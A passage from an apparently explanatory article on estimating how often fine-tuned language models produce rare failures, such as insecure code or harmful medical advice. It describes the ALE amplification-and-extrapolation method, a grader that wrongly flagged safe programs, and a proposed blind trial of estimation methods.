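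The method can reuse existing answers when people change their minds about what counts as a failure. A developer might need to do this after clinicians point out a subtler kind of bad advice. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused the answers they already had, the best-grouped version was within about 3% of the reference rate at each new threshold. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold. But each estimate covers only one prompt, so a low rate on that prompt is no reason to stop correcting answers to other prompts.

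### Measuring a correction by reversing it

The ALE method (short for "amplify, locate, estimate") is the closest match to the developer's problem, because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate how fine-tuning changed the probability of each possible next token and then push the model in the opposite direction. If $M$ is the model before fine-tuning and $N$ the model after it, the probability of token $u$ after text $h$ becomes

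$$\log p_\alpha(u\mid h) = \log p_M(u\mid h) + \alpha\big[\log p_M(u\mid h) - \log p_N(u\mid h)\big] - \log Z_\alpha(h)$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values exaggerate whatever fine-tuning had suppressed, until the failure is common enough to count.

The method uses unlabelled answers to choose an amplification level $\alpha^*$ at which failures are common but their rate has not begun to level off. It then labels about 1,000 answers at that level. The failed answers also reveal how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, through the token probabilities that the models have already calculated. If $P^*$ is the measured failure rate and $s$ is the slope of its logarithm, the estimate at any other level $\beta$ is

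$$\hat P(\beta) = P^*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

In one test, the amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 answers, or 12%, at $\alpha^* = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.5, the fine-tuned model would fail about 3 times in 100,000. A slope of 1.3 would roughly triple this estimate, so a small error in the slope changes the result substantially over this distance.

Reichherzer and colleagues used ALE to estimate how often fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct sampling, some of which were below 1 in 10,000. The largest errors were an estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. The comparison included only cases where direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it does not cover the rarest failures.

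ALE could miss the failures that a weak correction leaves behind, because reversing the fine-tuning brings back the behaviours that the fine-tuning suppressed. If a correction stopped a model from telling users to quit their medication but had no effect on replies that praise them for quitting, the amplified model might mostly tell users to quit. The estimate could then be too low, and the developer would stop the correction too early. In some of the longer coding tasks, the amplified model produced few or none of the specific failures that the fine-tuned model still made. ALE's main estimate was usually close even in these cases, but one of them was the eight-fold underestimate.

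A faulty grader can cause the opposite mistake. For two of the coding targets, every failure in the direct count was a program that loaded a file safely but mishandled an error. The benchmark's security test rejected these programs, although they did not contain the security flaw it was meant to detect. A developer who relied on the count would have kept correcting a flaw that might no longer exist.

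ALE requires full access to both models' token probabilities, and the experiments covered one base model, fixed prompts and mostly short pieces of code. Reichherzer and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI for much of the work, including developing the theory and proofs, designing and running the experiments, interpreting the results and writing the paper. They say they reviewed all of it, but an independent replication would still be valuable.

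### A blind trial of the methods

Researchers could test these methods on models whose true failure rates they know. They could reuse the small model from the experiment proposed earlier, which shows an unwanted trait in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and train corrected copies with half, nine-tenths or nearly all of the failures removed. Sampling ten million answers from each model would establish the true rates. The original would produce about 1,000 failures and the half-corrected copy about 500.

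Separate teams would then get 10,000 graded answers from each model, without knowing which model was which, and decide whether each one needed more correction. Direct counting would find about one failure in the original model and usually none in the half-corrected copy, so a method that reliably told them apart would be an advance. Some teams would get test prompts that left out one risky kind, and some would get grades with 1% false flags. The organisers could score the estimates with Parulekar and Liu's formula and set the penalty for underestimates before the trial began.

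Such a trial could not show whether next month's users will resemble last month's. A company could check this by using a sample of 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 100,000 would be, publishing the forecast before a model's release, and comparing it with what it measured on real prompts afterwards. If the forecasts were too low mainly when new kinds of prompt appeared, it would help most to find those prompts sooner, for instance with the screening methods described earlier. If they were too low even on familiar prompts, a reassuring forecast would not justify a weaker correction. If the forecasts were accurate, a developer could begin with a damped correction and strengthen it only when measurements showed that this was necessary.
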